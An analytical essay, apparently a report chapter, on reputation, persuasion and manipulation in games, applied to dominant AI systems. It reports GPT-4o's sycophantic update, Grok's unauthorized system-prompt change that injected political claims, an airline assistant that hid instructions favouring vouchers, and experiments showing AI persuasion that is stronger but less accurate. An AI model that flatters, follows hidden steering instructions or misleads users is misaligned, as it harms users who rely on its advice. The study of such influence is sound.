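Suppose the small players think there is a small chance m that the large player is a commitment type, which is generous in every period. Otherwise it is a normal type, which maximizes its own payoff. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved that, given this belief, a sufficiently patient large player earns at least close to its commitment payoff in every Nash equilibrium.

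*Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) explains the simplest case, in which these are the only two types and nobody randomizes. Either the normal type is also generous in every period, or there is a first period in which it plans to be harsh. If it is generous in that period instead, everybody concludes that it is the commitment type and complies from then on. The normal type therefore has at most one bad period if it imitates the commitment type. In the running example, with a discount factor δ of 0.99, it earns an average of at least 7.9 points per period.

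The small players may take longer to make up their minds, because the normal type may randomize or because they suspect something else, for example that the large player will be generous for a year and then turn harsh. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, sets out the general argument. Let p_t be the probability that the small players give to generosity in period t, before they see what happens. The commitment type is generous for certain, so by Bayes' rule a generous period changes their belief in that type from b to b/p_t. After T generous periods, the belief is

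m / (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T).

A belief cannot exceed 1, so the product of the p_t is at least m. If k of them are no higher than some level h, the product is at most h^k. Therefore h^k ≥ m, which means that

k ≤ ln m / ln h.

With m = 0.01 and h = 0.5, k is at most six. Each time the small players assign generosity a 50% chance and then see it happen, the probability they assign to the commitment type doubles. It rises from 1% to 64% after six such periods, and a seventh doubling would take it past 100%.

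In the running example, small players refuse only when they put the chance of generosity at one in three or less. Each generous period that surprises them this much at least triples their belief, so it can happen only four times. The normal type can always choose to be generous in every period. It then loses 2 points in at most four periods and earns 8 in all the others. The worst case is that the four bad periods come first, which gives an average payoff of

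8δ⁴ − 2(1 − δ⁴).

At δ = 0.99, this is 7.6 points. No equilibrium can give the large player less, because it could switch to this strategy. If the small players needed an even chance of generosity before they complied, there could be six bad periods, and the bound would be 7.4. At the original threshold, even if they gave the commitment type only a one-in-a-million chance, they could refuse at most twelve times, and the bound would be 6.9. The bound is much lower for an impatient large player. At δ = 0.9, it is 4.6 when m is 0.01 and 0.8 when m is one in a million.

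The bound does not depend on the number of small players. They all watch the same record, so the dominant player can use one generous period to persuade a billion people as easily as ten people. A small player has no comparable power. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that one member of a large anonymous group hardly changes what the others do by imitating a commitment type.

The small players have to consider the generous type possible. Mailath notes that if the only alternative they can imagine is a type that is always harsh, the set of equilibria hardly changes. A company with a long history of broken promises may therefore be unable to start building a reputation, however patient it is.

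### What the large player can and cannot get away with

Manea also gives an upper bound on the large player's payoff by applying the same lemma to the normal type. In all but a limited number of periods, the small players respond correctly to what the normal type actually does, so a patient large player cannot earn much more than it could by openly committing itself.

The open commitment that is best for the large player may still leave the small players with very little. Suppose the large player commits to being generous in a random 34% of periods. A small player who complies then gains 1.02 points on average and loses 1, so everybody complies. The large player earns 10 − 0.68 = 9.32 points per period, compared with 8 if it is always generous. Small players comply in both cases, but their net gain from complying is 0.02 points per period under the 34% commitment and 2 under constant generosity.

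Levine and Fudenberg's second paper on the subject, *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992), extends the result to such mixed commitments and to noisy observation. The extension requires that the small players can eventually distinguish the large player's strategies using what they observe.

Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, present a newer proof by Olivier Gossner that shows how much noise matters. It measures how wrong the small players' forecasts are by relative entropy,

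d = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)],

where p(y) is the true probability of signal y and q(y) is the forecast. If the large player behaves like the commitment type, the small players' forecast of the whole history gives a weight of at least m to the truth. Its relative entropy can then be at most −ln m. This total is the sum of the expected errors in the separate periods, so there is a fixed budget of error for the entire game. With m = 0.01, the budget is 4.6. A small player refuses only if its forecast is wrong by at least some amount d*, so the expected number of periods with refusals is at most 4.6/d*.

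Suppose now that the small players learn about generosity only from a public signal that is sometimes wrong. For the running example, the calculation gives:

| How often the signal is right | Most periods of refusal to expect | Lowest average payoff, δ = 0.99 | Lowest average payoff, δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 4.2 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| 90% | 7.4 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| 60% | 129 | no useful bound | 6.7 |

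Noise delays a reputation, but it can also make the reputation more valuable relative to having none. In Mailath and Samuelson's running example, a firm chooses high or low effort and each customer chooses a customized or a standard product. The firm earns 1 if it chooses low effort and customers buy the standard product, and 2 if it chooses high effort and they buy the customized one. Suppose customers see only a signal of the firm's effort that is right two-thirds of the time. If they know the firm is the normal type, it chooses low effort in every period and earns 1, however patient it is. If they think it might be a type that always chooses high effort, a patient firm earns close to 2.

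### When a reputation cannot form

Small players must also be able to observe the conduct that would persuade them. Mailath and Samuelson describe a game in which the firm chooses its effort only if a customer buys. If nobody buys, customers never learn whether the firm would have made an effort. The game therefore has an equilibrium in which the firm earns nothing, even though customers think it might be the commitment type.

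*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies games in which the players' actions affect the chance that the relationship ends for good. Permanent exit can make a reputation useless even to a patient player whose actions everyone observes perfectly.

In these arguments, each small player cares only about the current period. In Celentani and Pesendorfer's tax example, households also consider the taxes they expect in later years. If households know the government is the normal type, nobody invests in any equilibrium, even if everyone is very patient. But a government that is patient enough achieves its best commitment payoff if households think it might be a commitment type.

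Their result weakens if a mistake cannot be undone. In another of their examples, a government wants to open its market to foreign competition, but only after domestic firms have invested enough to survive. Firms that don't believe it will open the market do not invest. If it opens the market to prove that it is serious, those firms go out of business and never return, so they learn that the policy is real too late to respond to it.

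A purchase of a durable good is also irreversible. In Celentani and Pesendorfer's example, half of the buyers value the good at 5 and the other half at 2. A seller who could commit to a price of 5 would earn an average of 2.5 per buyer, while a seller without a reputation earns close to 2. A reputation secures the higher amount if the seller is much more patient than the buyers, but may fail to do so if they are equally patient.

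Having many opponents helps the large player only if each is negligible. *Competition, Reputation, and Market Power* finds that several long-lived opponents can severely restrict a dominant player's ability to build a reputation. A non-negligible opponent may refuse to comply today because it worries about how the large player would react later, a worry that negligible players don't have.

### Why reputations fade

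The bounds above concern average payoffs calculated at the start of the game. However, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2002) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that under noisy observation, a normal type almost surely loses its reputation in the long run. The result covers a reputation for any conduct that would not be part of an equilibrium if everyone knew the large player's type.

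To see why, suppose that the signal is right 90% of the time, and that the small players are 99.9% sure they face the commitment type and expect the normal type to be harsh. A bad signal divides the odds of the commitment type by nine, so their belief falls only to 99.1%, and they all comply in the next period. The large player therefore saves 2 points by being harsh once and loses almost nothing. If it stays harsh, a second bad signal in a row lowers the belief to 92%, a third to 58%, and a fourth to 13%, at which point all the small players refuse.

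With perfect observation, a reputation can last forever, because a single harsh period would reveal the normal type, and the fear of this can keep it generous. When observation is noisy, every signal could have come from the commitment type by accident, so a single lapse never proves that the dominant player is the normal type.

Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need some source of new uncertainty about the large player's type, for example if that type changes from time to time. A new owner or a new version of an AI model might have this effect, though this is an inference. Such a change would also put at risk any trust the previous owner or version had earned.

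Noise also explains why the service provider studied by Faingold and Sannikov invests nothing if customers know it is the normal type, however patient it is and however informative the signals are. Suppose the provider can change its investment at intervals of length Δ. The gain from skimping for one interval is proportional to Δ, so to deter it, skimping must raise the probability of punishment by an amount proportional to Δ. A test that does this mistakenly punishes an honest provider with a probability proportional to √Δ. If the interval becomes 100 times shorter, the gain from skimping falls by a factor of 100, but the probability of mistaken punishment in each interval falls only by a factor of ten. As the intervals shrink, mistaken punishments eventually destroy more value than cooperation creates.

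When customers are unsure of the provider's type, the provider again has a reason to invest. As it becomes more patient, its payoff rises from 0 towards the commitment payoff of 2. It never imitates the commitment type perfectly, because customers would then learn nothing from the quality they see, and a good result would no longer improve its reputation. It invests only when its reputation is middling, because one more good or bad result barely changes customers' minds when they are nearly certain either way. As in the discrete game, its reputation eventually disappears.

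### Small players who learn from experience

Everything so far assumes that small players form correct expectations, which is a demanding assumption for shoppers or app users. Many people instead try things and do more of what has worked. No-regret learning describes a large class of such behavior. A learner's regret after T periods is what the best single action would have earned over all T periods, minus what the learner earned. A learning rule is no-regret if regret divided by T approaches zero as T grows, whatever the other players do.

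Suppose the small players follow such rules and the large player is generous in a random 34% of periods. Always complying earns 0.02 points per period on average and always refusing earns nothing, so a learner who refused half the time would keep earning 0.01 points per period less than by always complying. No-regret learners must therefore end up complying nearly all the time. They don't need to know the policy or form any belief about the large player's type.

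Learning takes much longer if the advantage is small, so a large player that wants quick results has to offer more than the bare minimum. Suppose the learners use multiplicative weights, a standard rule that shifts probability towards actions with better past results. If the large player is always generous, they are guaranteed to refuse in at most about 9% of the first 100 periods. If it is generous in 34% of periods, the same guarantee takes a million periods.

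Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan showed in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) that a strategic player can always get close to its commitment payoff from a no-regret learner, and can sometimes get more. For example, suppose a platform can offer its sellers open or closed terms, and each seller can expand, stay as they are, or leave for a rival:

| Seller's choice | Seller's payoff, open terms | Seller's payoff, closed terms | Platform's payoff, open terms | Platform's payoff, closed terms |
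|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Leave | −1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |

If the platform commits to closed terms more than half of the time, sellers leave. If it commits to them half of the time or less, it cannot earn more than 0. But it can earn more by offering open terms for 500 periods and then closed terms for 500, if sellers mostly choose the option with the best total so far. Sellers expand during the open periods and for about 50 periods after the change, until their losses cancel their earlier gains. Then they stay. Leaving would now earn them 1 point per period, but its total still includes 500 points of losses from the open periods, so it catches up with staying only at the very end. The platform earns 2 points per period from each seller in the last 450 periods, which averages 0.9 per period over all 1,000.

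These sellers have no regret by the definition above. They finish with a total of about 0, and no single choice would have earned more over the full 1,000 periods. But they would have earned 450 more points by leaving in every period when they stayed. Swap regret counts losses of this kind, and Deng and colleagues showed that the dominant player cannot get more than the commitment payoff from a learner without swap regret. The strategy also works less well if sellers come and go. A seller who arrives in period 501 has seen only closed terms and leaves soon afterwards.

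A large player can also steer learners with payments. Suppose people gain 2 points by joining a network if most others join, but lose 1 point if few do. If nobody is a member, nobody wants to be first. The large player can offer everyone insurance that pays 1.1 points to anyone who joins when few others do. Joining is now better whatever others do, so learners join, and once most have joined, the large player no longer pays anything. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023), Brian Hu Zhang and colleagues showed that payments can move learners to a chosen equilibrium while the average payment per period approaches zero. The total payment eventually exceeds any fixed budget, because some no-regret learners keep experimenting. Although the same rule applies to everyone, the large player still needs to know who joined in order to pay them.

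### Two changes that reached users together

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users and endorsed doubtful plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Automated evaluations and small-scale user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off.

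One update changed how the assistant treated a very large number of users, and OpenAI did not need to know anything about individual users to do this. No single user could have prevented the change by rating replies differently, but users' ratings had helped to produce it, and their combined complaints helped to end it. The case is weaker evidence about influence on what people do. OpenAI did not report how many users made different decisions because of the flattery, it described the change as a mistake, and no one had announced a policy for users to respond to. Users who trusted the new version presumably relied on their experience with earlier ones, much as the sellers kept expanding for a while after the terms had changed.

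In the second case, on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. According to xAI, someone had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, without authorization. The change, which involved no retraining, instructed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said this violated its internal policies, and promised to publish Grok's system prompts and have staff monitor its answers around the clock.

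Someone apparently acting against the company's rules changed the answers that many people received at once by writing a few lines of text. It would be a mistake to treat the company in such a case as a single large player with one goal. Its reputation also gives users limited protection, because it is based on past behavior and an insider may act differently. There is little reason to think the replies persuaded many people. They were so out of place that users noticed within hours, but an instruction that affected only answers to relevant questions would have been much harder to spot.

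## Influence through information: persuading many people at once

The line somebody added to Grok's instructions could affect what users did only by changing what they believed. Kamenica (2019) calls this kind of influence persuasion. In Bayesian persuasion, the audience knows how the sender produces its messages and draws correct conclusions from them. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed that a sender can often influence even this audience a great deal.

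### An adviser and its users

Suppose an adviser recommends products to a user. Each product has a 30% chance of being good. The user gains 1 point by buying a good product and loses 1 by buying a bad one, so she buys if she thinks the product is at least 50% likely to be good. The adviser earns 1 point per sale, whatever the quality. It chooses a rule for when to recommend a product and cannot depart from it. The user knows the rule.

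Without advice, the user never buys. If the adviser recommends only good products, she buys 30% of the time. The adviser does better by recommending every good product and 3/7 of the bad ones, which comes to 30 good and 30 bad products out of 100. A recommended product is then good with probability one half, so the user buys it, and she now buys 60% of the time. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's version, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate and a judge decides. The judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that 70% are innocent.

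No rule can achieve more than 60%. The user's beliefs after the adviser's messages must average 30%, because messages don't change how many products are good. If she buys in a share q of cases, and each time believes the product has at least a 50% chance of being good, the average is at least 0.5q, so q is at most 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this averaging condition is the only restriction on what a sender can make a rational audience believe. To find the most a sender can get in general, one can plot the sender's payoff against the audience's belief, draw the lowest concave curve that never falls below the plot, and read its height at the initial belief. In the example, the plot jumps from 0 to 1 at a belief of 50%, so the curve rises in a straight line up to that point and reaches 0.6 at 30%.

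Under the adviser's best rule, the user gains nothing from the advice, since her good and bad purchases cancel out. If she strictly preferred to follow the recommendations, the adviser could recommend a few more bad products. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same for a firm that designs a free trial. With the best trial, some customers learn for certain that the product is not for them, and the rest are just willing to buy.

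The user's own research may not help her either. Suppose she has a free test that exposes 20% of bad products. An adviser that expects her to use it recommends 37.5 bad products out of every 100 instead of 30. The test catches 7.5 of them, and she again buys 30 good and 30 bad. She benefits only if the test exposes more than 57% of bad products.

The adviser profits from revealing partial information because the user makes a yes-or-no decision. Kamenica and Gentzkow also study a lobbyist who funds research to influence a politician who adjusts policy a little with every change in belief. The lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy and a fixed policy that the lobby favors. The lobbyist does best to reveal everything if the socially best policy has more than half the weight, and nothing if it has less.

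Now suppose the adviser has many users, each considering a different product. Each user cares only about their own purchase and gets a separate message, and the adviser's profit is the sum of its sales. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the sender can then treat each receiver as a separate problem. The adviser therefore sells to 60% of users on average, whether there are ten or a billion. With a million users and independent product quality, it makes about 600,000 sales, with a standard deviation of about 490. The bounds on pivotal players don't restrict this kind of influence, because no user has to believe that their choice will affect what the adviser does later.

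### One message for everyone or one for each person

The number of users matters if the adviser's profit depends on how many people buy at the same time. Suppose seven users consider the same product, which is good 30% of the time. The adviser recommends a good product to all seven. If the product is bad, the adviser can either recommend it publicly to all seven 3/7 of the time, or always recommend it privately to three users chosen at random. Both methods mislead each user equally often and produce the same average sales. But an adviser that needs at least three sales to stay in business always gets them with private messages, compared with 60% of the time with a public one. If it needs all seven sales, the public message succeeds 60% of the time and private messages succeed 30% of the time.

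In *Private Bayesian persuasion*, Arieli and Babichenko (2019) work out the sender's best rule both when an additional buyer is worth more to the sender the more others buy and when an additional buyer is worth less.

The choice between public and private messages matters especially in votes, because a proposal needs a certain number of supporters and gains nothing from more. Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020), in *Persuading Strategic Voters*, consider a government that wants a committee of three to ban cars on certain days, which requires two votes. Everyone initially thinks the ban has a 30% chance of being beneficial, and members want to approve it only if they think the chance is at least one half. A public message gets the ban approved 60% of the time, as in the adviser example. Independent private messages achieve only about 58%, because misleading messages sometimes reach only one member,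 which is too few, or all three, which is one more than needed.

The government can get 75% of bans approved if it coordinates the private messages and members vote according to their own beliefs. When the ban is harmful, each member can receive a favorable message at most 3/7 of the time, or they would stop trusting such messages. Across the three members, that allows an average of 9/7 misleading messages per harmful ban. Since two are enough to win the vote, the government can get 9/14 of harmful bans approved.

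A more careful member would see through this. If the ban is beneficial, all three members receive a favorable message, and one vote makes no difference. A member's vote decides the outcome only when the ban is harmful, so anyone who receives a favorable message should vote against it. The government can avoid the problem by sending favorable messages to one more member than it needs, so that nobody's vote is ever decisive. With three members, this means sending the message to all of them, which brings the result back to 60%. In larger groups, the extra message costs little. The formulas that Kerman and colleagues derive give the following approval rates:

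| Voters | Votes needed | Public message | Private messages, voters ignore whether they are decisive | Private messages, voters take this into account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 80% | 67.5% |
| 101 | 51 | 60% | 89% | 88% |
| Very many | Half | 60% | 90% | 90% |

Influence grows with N here, but the last column depends on a weak kind of equilibrium. Voters who know they are never decisive lose nothing by following the message or by ignoring it. Chan, Li and Wang (2015), in *Discriminatory Persuasion*, point out that by this logic a sender could recommend approval to everyone every time and always win. They therefore require that a larger number of favorable messages be stronger evidence for the proposal, and that no voter use a strategy that is never better than another and sometimes worse. A later version, *Pivotal Persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues,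 2018), assumes instead that each voter loses something personally by voting for the proposal. Private messages still raise the chance of approval, but it cannot reach 100% if no voter would approve the proposal when deciding alone without persuasion.

Even with the stricter requirements of the 2015 paper, three voters are enough for private messages to do better than a public one, provided the voters differ. Suppose a proposal is equally likely to be good or bad and needs two votes. Each voter gains 1 point if a good proposal passes. If a bad one passes, voter 1 loses 2 points, voter 2 loses 4 and voter 3 loses 6. Applied to 32 good and 32 bad proposals, the best rules recommend approval as follows:

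| Who is told to approve | Public: good | Public: bad | Private: good | Private: bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters 1 and 2 | 32 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| Voters 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Voters 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Nobody | 0 | 24 | 0 | 22 |

Under the public rule, voter 2 breaks even, gaining 32 points from good proposals and losing 32 from bad ones. But voter 1 gains 16 points overall, so the sender has given voter 1 more evidence than it needed to. Private messages let the sender use some of this evidence to persuade voter 3. All three voters now break even, and two more bad proposals pass, which raises the approval rate from 62.5% to 65.6%. Exactly two voters receive a recommendation each time, so each knows that their vote is decisive and still has no reason to refuse.

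The voters can undo this by comparing messages. If voter 2 learns that the other recommendation went to voter 1, the proposal is good in 20 cases and bad in 8. Approving it would then gain 20 points and lose 32, so voter 2 refuses. Chan and colleagues conclude that private persuasion does no better than public persuasion if all voters can freely share their messages. It also has no advantage if the proposal needs everyone's vote.

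In large majority elections, a sender may be able to achieve much more. *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Large Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2019) shows that additional messages can bring about any outcome in any state of the world, even if voters also have noisy information from other sources. But this only means that some equilibrium produces the outcome, and the sender may not be able to choose which equilibrium the voters play. An AI assistant that talks to many voters separately could in principle coordinate private messages like these. This is an inference, and the models assume that voters know the rule that determines the messages.

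Public messages can harm voters too. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example in which a proposal benefits one of three voters by 1.1 points and harms each of the others by 1 point, and nobody knows who will benefit. Each voter expects to lose 0.3 points, so they all reject it. A politician then commissions a public study that identifies one of the two losers. The other two voters now each have an even chance of being the winner and expect to gain 0.05 points, so they approve. The proposal therefore always passes, two votes to one. Before the results are known, every voter expects to lose 0.3 points from the politician's plan, even though they will all interpret the study correctly. If approval had to be unanimous, the politician would have to convince everyone at once, and no voter could end up worse off on average than without the study.

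### When the adviser cannot bind itself

All these results assume the sender must follow its rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples where this is realistic. US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favors the defendant, and researchers must register clinical trials before enrolling patients. Many advisers face no such constraint. If the game is played once, an adviser free to say anything recommends every product, and a user who understands this buys nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can never gain more in another communication game than it can with commitment, so 60% is also the limit for an adviser that relies on its credibility.

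Suppose the adviser meets a new user in every period, and everyone learns afterwards whether it recommended the product and whether the product was good. It can then build credibility by recommending only good products. If it ever recommends a bad one, all later users ignore it. Recommending a bad product gains one sale today and loses 0.3 sales in every later period, so the adviser does better by being honest if its discount factor δ is at least 0.77.

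The 60% rule does not work in this setting, however patient the adviser is. Let V be the highest average payoff per period that the adviser can get in any equilibrium. Some message must lead users to refuse, because a product is good only 30% of the time, and the adviser must sometimes send this message when the product is bad. It makes no sale in that period and can expect at most V afterwards, so its payoff when the product is bad is at most δV. When the product is good, its payoff is at most (1 − δ) + δV. Therefore

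V ≤ 0.3(1 − δ) + δV,

which means that V is at most 0.3. To keep the adviser willing to admit that some products are bad, users have to respond to each misleading recommendation by buying less later. This costs the adviser at least as much as the extra sale brings in.

Nobody can tell a misleading recommendation that the rule allows from one that it forbids. An independent party could solve this problem by using a random draw to decide when the adviser may recommend a bad product, and publishing the draw after the user has decided. Users could then check every recommendation against the draw. The adviser would sell 60% of the time and keep to the rule if δ is at least 0.625.

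A large number of users can take the place of the draw. Suppose the adviser serves N users in each period, each with a different product, and all recommendations and product qualities become public afterwards. The adviser recommends every good product and an equal number of bad ones, chosen at random, or all the bad ones if there are too few. A recommended product is then good at least half of the time, so users buy. Everyone can check the adviser by counting. It sells to 51% of users when N is two, 59% when N is ten, and almost 60% when N is a thousand. With a thousand users, it keeps to the rule if δ is at least about 0.63. This kind of influence gets stronger as N grows, unlike conditional influence with a single response for everybody, because the record of a large group shows whether the adviser follows a rule that involves chance.

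The reputation bounds in the previous section imply that the adviser can also reach nearly 60% if users think it may be a type that always recommends exactly 3/7 of bad products, and if they see enough of the record to tell that type from one that recommends everything.

Private messages weaken the record because each user sees only a small part of it. If users know only their own history with the adviser, each relationship works like the N = 1 case, and the adviser can sell at most 30% of the time. It may not achieve even that rate if users often leave. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a 70% chance that a user returns, the adviser gives that user's next purchase a weight of only 0.67, less than the 0.77 that honesty requires. A public record would keep the same adviser honest, because future users would also react to how it had treated earlier ones. If users buy only once and never share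 their experiences, the adviser loses nothing by misleading them, and users who understand this ignore its recommendations. The adviser could also be honest with journalists and reviewers while misleading everyone else.

Privacy therefore helps a sender whose rule people already believe, as with the three voters. But it makes it harder for a sender without commitment to become believable, unless the audience trusts the sender without checking.

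### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Users who trust without checking fall outside Bayesian persuasion. If the adviser recommends every product to users who believe that it recommends only good ones, they buy every time and lose 0.4 points on average:

| Adviser's rule | What users believe | Share who buy | User's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | The truth | 0% | 0 |
| Recommend only good products | The truth | 30% | 0.3 |
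| Also recommend 3/7 of bad products | The truth | 60% | 0 |
| Recommend everything | It recommends only good products | 100% | −0.4 |

Manipulation can be defined formally in this model. Let μ(s) be the probability that a user would assign to the product being good after message s if they knew the sender's actual rule and reasoned correctly. Let ν(s) be the probability the user actually assigns. The sender manipulates the user with message s if ν(s) leads the user to an action that the sender prefers to the one μ(s) would lead to. This definition covers senders that hide their rule and senders that exploit mistakes in reasoning. It does not require intent, which is useful if the sender is a program.

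When people decide only for themselves, the sales record can be evidence of manipulation. Users who reason correctly never lose on average by listening to the adviser, so if well over half of the products they buy turn out to be bad, something has misled them. Kamenica and Gentzkow likewise regard systematic harm to the audience as a sign of limited rationality. The test does not work for votes, because all three voters in Alonso and Câmara's example lose without making any mistake.

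One objection to the definition is that it makes disclosure a complete defense. Under it, an adviser that publishes its 3/7 rule manipulates no one, even though half of what it sells is bad and its users gain nothing from the advice. Many people would still call this manipulation, and Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a receiver who knows that the sender acts "with the intent of manipulating her action". In the adviser's defense, the user is no worse off than without advice and is free to ignore it. But she could have gained 0.3 points from an honest adviser, and the definition does not count that loss.

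The airline assistant followed hidden instructions to promote a voucher over a refund. Under this definition, it manipulated any customer who took its recommendation for impartial advice and would have chosen the refund if they had known about the instructions. A customer who assumed that the assistant would favor the airline may have discounted the advice correctly. Jiang and colleagues measured how often the assistants' replies promoted the hidden goal, but not how many customers those replies would have misled.

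## Measuring a dominant AI system's influence on each user

Finding out how many customers the airline's assistant would mislead requires comparing what they buy with what they would have bought from an assistant without the hidden instructions. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) turns this comparison into a general measure. A platform's performative power is the largest average change in users' behavior that it can cause by changing its own conduct.

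### The quantity to estimate

Let N be the number of users, and let z(u) describe what user u does under the platform's current conduct. Let F be the set of things the platform could do instead, and let z_f(u) describe what user u would do if it chose action f from this set. Performative power is

P = sup over f in F of (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where the sum runs over all users and dist measures how far apart two behaviors are. For time spent watching videos, dist could be the difference in hours. For a yes-or-no choice, it could be 1 if the choice changes and 0 if it doesn't. The "sup" picks out the action with the largest average effect.

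The effect of any single action is therefore a lower bound on P. If a platform moves a button and 3 users in 100 change what they buy, P is at least 0.03, even if nobody has tested the platform's other options. An experiment that compares group averages can miss some influence. If a new policy makes half of all users watch an hour more and the other half an hour less, the average does not change, but P is at least one hour.

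Because the formula divides by N, P stays the same when a larger population reacts in the same way. Whether P falls with N depends on which actions F contains. In the version of the running example where complying brings a small player 3 points back under generosity, switching everybody's expectations from harshness to generosity raises compliance from 0% to 100%, so P is 1 for a thousand small players and for a billion. With the original payoffs, a large player that has one response for everybody can give at most 144 small players a reason to comply, by the variance bound, so P is at most about 0.14 for a thousand small players and 0.00014 for a million. P is 1 again if the large player can respond to each small player separately.

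Hardt and colleagues also worked out what P depends on in a model where users put effort into changing their behavior to get a better decision from an algorithm. A monopolist has the most power if it can tailor its decisions to individuals, because each user will put in effort worth up to the full value of the service. Outside options reduce that power, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes may have none.

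A firm with little performative power can do no better than predict what its users will do anyway, but a firm with a lot may gain by steering them toward behavior that is easier to predict or more profitable.

### Rearranging search results

In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison services in its search results and displaying its own in prominent boxes. The case depended partly on how many clicks a search engine can redirect this way. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this without Google's cooperation. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results page, usually in about 40 milliseconds, before the user saw it. For each search, the extension chose at random between the original page and several altered versions. Some altered versions swapped two results, and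 others hid the advertisements or shopping boxes.

Over five months, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 participants, almost all on Google. The researchers kept 45,625 after discarding some, including those from each person's first four days, when people might still have been thinking about the experiment. The first result received 43% of clicks in its normal place and 24% when it traded places with the second, a drop of 19 percentage points. Its share fell by 27 points when it traded places with the third. On pages where Google would normally show a shopping box, the combination of boxes, advertisements and a move down one place reduced the first result's clicks by 66%.

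In every arrangement, the first result got the most clicks. Google's own first choice did better at the top than the other results did, which suggests that people also pay attention to quality. A user may click the top result because it takes the least effort or because she trusts Google to put the best one first. The experiment cannot separate these reasons, so the 19 points may combine common-policy and informational influence.

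The participants were acquaintances and contacts of the researchers, so other people may react differently. Because the extension drew a new arrangement for each search, it measured only immediate reactions. Users who got worse results every day might learn to scroll down or change search engines. The Commission had to stop its own experiment on Bing after a week because the altered results were noticeably worse.

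### How far one conversation moves people

Most experiments on AI systems measure opinions rather than clicks. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 language models for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The models were instructed to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

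A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by 11.8 points compared with the control group, GPT-4.5 by 10.5, and a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 by 8.6. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size and differ in their later training. In a direct comparison, the newer version moved opinions by 3.5 points more, slightly above the gain the researchers would expect from training a model with 100 times as much computing power. An ordinary update can therefore change how persuasive a company's assistant is to all its users.

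Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be persuasive. The instruction to provide facts and evidence also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For example, it reduced the share of accurate claims by the newer GPT-4o to 62%, from 78% under other instructions.

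In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters during real election campaigns to a chatbot supporting either their own candidate or the opponent (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*). Smithsonian magazine reports that in the United States, the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters almost 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot for Donald Trump moved Harris supporters more than 2 points toward him. The shifts averaged about ten points in Canada and Poland, where Scientific American puts the samples at about 1,500 and 2,100 people. David Rand, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the American effect was not huge but "substantially bigger" than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

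A comparison with human persuaders gives a better idea of what these numbers mean. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not learn whether they were writing to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. All the persuaders in the table argued about British policy issues:

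| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with control | AI's additional shift |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

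The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

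The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had made things up. Under the previous section's definition, participants were manipulated if they would have discounted the arguments had they known how unreliable those arguments were. The experiments did not test how many would have done so.

The 2026 study also measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked with the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked with professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

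A firm with 18 canvassers can hold 18 conversations at a time, but an AI system can hold millions. Each user's shift should still be about the same size as in the experiment.

### What personalization adds

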